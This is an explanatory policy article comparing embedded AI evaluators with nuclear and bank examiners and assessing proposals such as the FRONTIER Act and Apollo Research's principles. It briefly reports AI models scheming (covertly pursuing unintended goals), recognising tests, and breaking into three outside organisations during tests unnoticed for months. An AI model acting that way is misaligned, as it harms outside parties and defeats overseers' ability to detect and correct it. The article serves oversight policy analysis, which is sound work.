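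AI models change quickly, which makes standards for them harder to write. The NRC has used broadly the same oversight process since 2000, because reactors change slowly and most American reactors are decades old. A test designed for one AI model may be too easy for its successor a few months later, or the successor may recognise it as a test. Chen and colleagues add that testing is becoming expensive. Running several AI agents through one hacking benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits, not including the cost of the engineers who set it up.

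### What evaluators have that examiners lack

Evaluators can publish their findings, which bank examiners generally cannot do. SVB's customers learned about its 31 open findings only after the bank had failed. Supervisors have a good reason for secrecy, since news that a bank is weak can start a run that makes it fail. An AI company has no depositors, and its reasons for secrecy are to protect trade secrets and avoid helping criminals or rivals. Those reasons apply more to particular pieces of evidence than to the conclusion that a safety practice is poor.

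Publication can also bring in people who do have legal power. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the industry and that California is suing OpenAI. Either could read an evaluator's report and demand the evidence behind it. Investors may read the reports too, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. A published finding is much weaker than an order, but it could hurt a company more than a confidential letter.

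The other advantage is specialist skill. At Davis-Besse the residents saw rust and acid for years without knowing what the combination meant. Apollo's staff have spent years studying the behaviour they will look for at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says that the organisation showed in 2024 that leading models could scheme in controlled settings, meaning that they covertly pursued goals their developers had not intended. In 2025 Apollo worked with OpenAI to measure how well training reduced scheming. According to NPR, outside evaluators also bring knowledge of particular fields and can think of new ways to probe a system.

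Evaluators' skill is most useful when they have access to the development process. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and that testing the finished model could not have caught it. A model can also do serious damage inside the company before its release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it uses the model, and testing the model alone will not reveal those procedures.

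Anthropic's incidents support this. Its models broke into three outside organisations during tests, and nobody noticed until the company reviewed its records months later. An evaluator with access to those records might have found the break-ins sooner, but only by choosing to look at the relevant ones among a great many.

### Guarding against capture in a small field

Evaluators could easily adopt several of the safeguards that nuclear and bank regulators use. One is keeping people from evaluating companies in which they have a financial stake, which Apollo Research already does. The OCC's trouble with recusals suggests also recording the reason for each exception and checking for conflicts when assigning staff, instead of relying on people to mention them.

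Evaluators could also record how their conclusions change. If METR kept its draft from before Anthropic commented, and noted who asked for each change and why, a later reviewer could see whether the company had persuaded it to drop or soften any conclusions. The GAO could not check this at the OCC, because staff had deleted the drafts. The files would have to be confidential, but someone outside the team could read them after a fixed period. Evaluators could also let team members file dissents, as Segarra wanted to do.

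A ban on evaluators taking a job at the company for a year after leaving their post would copy the OCC's rule for lead examiners. It would have bigger drawbacks for evaluators, because AI companies hire from the same small pool of researchers as evaluation teams, and a strict ban might deter good candidates. Applying it only to the head of each team might be enough.

Rotation is the hardest to copy. If five AI developers each hosted six evaluators, as Anthropic does, there would be 30 posts. If evaluators stayed for two years and then spent a year away from all developers, so that their knowledge would be out of date before they moved to a rival, the field would need 45 people, and it's not clear that that many people with the right skills want the work. A two-year posting is already short by the NRC's standards, though it is long for a subject that changes this fast.

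Moving evaluators straight from one developer to another would need fewer people, but companies fear that the evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Bank examiners reassigned to a rival bank also know secrets, but they work for an agency that both banks have to deal with. Evaluation organisations could instead rotate staff between the embedded team and other work at the organisation. This limits how long anyone spends inside the company, though the organisation's relationship with the company continues.

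Having two organisations evaluate the same company would probably help more. Researchers could tell that state bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones because both rated the same banks. If METR and Apollo examined the same question at one developer and reached different answers, readers would learn something about both evaluators. OpenAI has four assessors but has given each a different question, so their answers will be hard to compare.

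A rule against companies choosing their own evaluators would have the widest effect. Nuclear plants don't choose their resident inspectors. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies to prevent what it called "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder. This would work only if there were enough evaluators. Anthropic also wanted developers to engage an evaluator with no financial ties to them. Accenture, which has a joint business with Anthropic, would be an awkward choice under that standard. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the law require independent evaluation, in addition to what California and New York already require.

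### What four proposals would change

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of the four that every major American developer has accepted. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump in late September 2026. NPR reports that the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. This could be a real change for companies that had no outside evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and OpenAI counts its November pilots towards it, so a company can apparently keep the pledge without giving anyone the access that Amodei and Altman promised.

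Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This would supply some of the missing standards, since evaluators could test a claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" and find it false. The principles cover only the risk that models secretly work against their developers, and Apollo calls them a minimal starting point.

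OpenAI has put part of this into practice. The four claims that Apollo is testing there closely match four that Apollo published on 1 October and said every developer should be able to show before continuing. So OpenAI controls the access, but it did not simply invent the questions. Apollo had also argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, which the pilot doesn't provide. By early December, no other developer had announced that it was adopting the principles.

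On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a link between the pace of development and safety. The evaluators would have employee-like access and would judge whether a company's safety practices and risk controls were adequate, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico. This is a broader task than checking whether the company keeps its own promises.

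InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from Greece, gives the fullest description of the rest of the proposal. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models, and the authorities could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to help build its successors. If a skipped test came to light during the wait, the evaluators would have time to report it and the company to run it before the model did much of that work. Federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that followed them would still be liable for harm under ordinary civil law.

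Anthropic said it was voluntarily adopting parts of the outline, which was not a bill, but its trial waiting period is 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. President Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up, which makes early legislation along these lines unlikely. Some members of Congress want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

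The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the four, and would give outside reviewers the legal backing that embedded evaluators lack. The Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organizations". Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one to assess how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

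The verifier could demand unredacted documents and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would have a week to say whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send its response to the government and publish the report with any redactions.

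The skipped test would be harder to ignore under this bill. If the company had promised the test in its published safety framework, skipping it would break the law, because the bill requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The penalty is up to $1 million a day, so a month's delay in running the test could cost up to $30 million. If the verifier thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's training, release or internal use. One skipped test would rarely qualify, since "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

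The bill has gaps. It doesn't station anyone inside a company. Verifiers would get access "upon request", so, like bank examiners, they would have to know what to ask for. Companies would have to respond to a report by describing planned repairs, but any firm obligation to carry them out would have to come from later regulations or another part of the law. Companies could still redact trade secrets from the public version of the report, so it might look much like METR's November review. Officials, however, could read the full text and rule on whether the redactions went too far.

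Companies would also choose their own verifiers, so they could shop for lenient ones, as Anthropic warned. To counter this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair. That gives verifiers a strong reason to record every doubt, whatever their relationship with the staff. It may also produce long lists of minor problems, which banks complained about with their examiners. The GAO would report every year on how many verifiers there were and how independent they were.

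Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, support the bill. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) expect it to create a market for verification, which would draw experts out of AI companies and let insurers price the risks. They say organisations such as METR and Apollo already have the expertise. They do, but they have few experts, and the bill would require continuing assessments at every very large developer. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, so they can change with the technology. That flexibility also means a verifier must judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is a much vaguer test than a limit in a reactor's licence.

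Supporters of federal legislation also disagree about how much states should be able to regulate. According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that give developers new duties on risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Amodei wants states to be free to set stricter rules.

If Congress passed the bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to comply after the first suitable verifier got its licence. If the department used all its time, the first compulsory assessments might come 18 months or more after the bill became law.

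Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in committee in September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then take control of the House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill with Obernolte's party in the minority.
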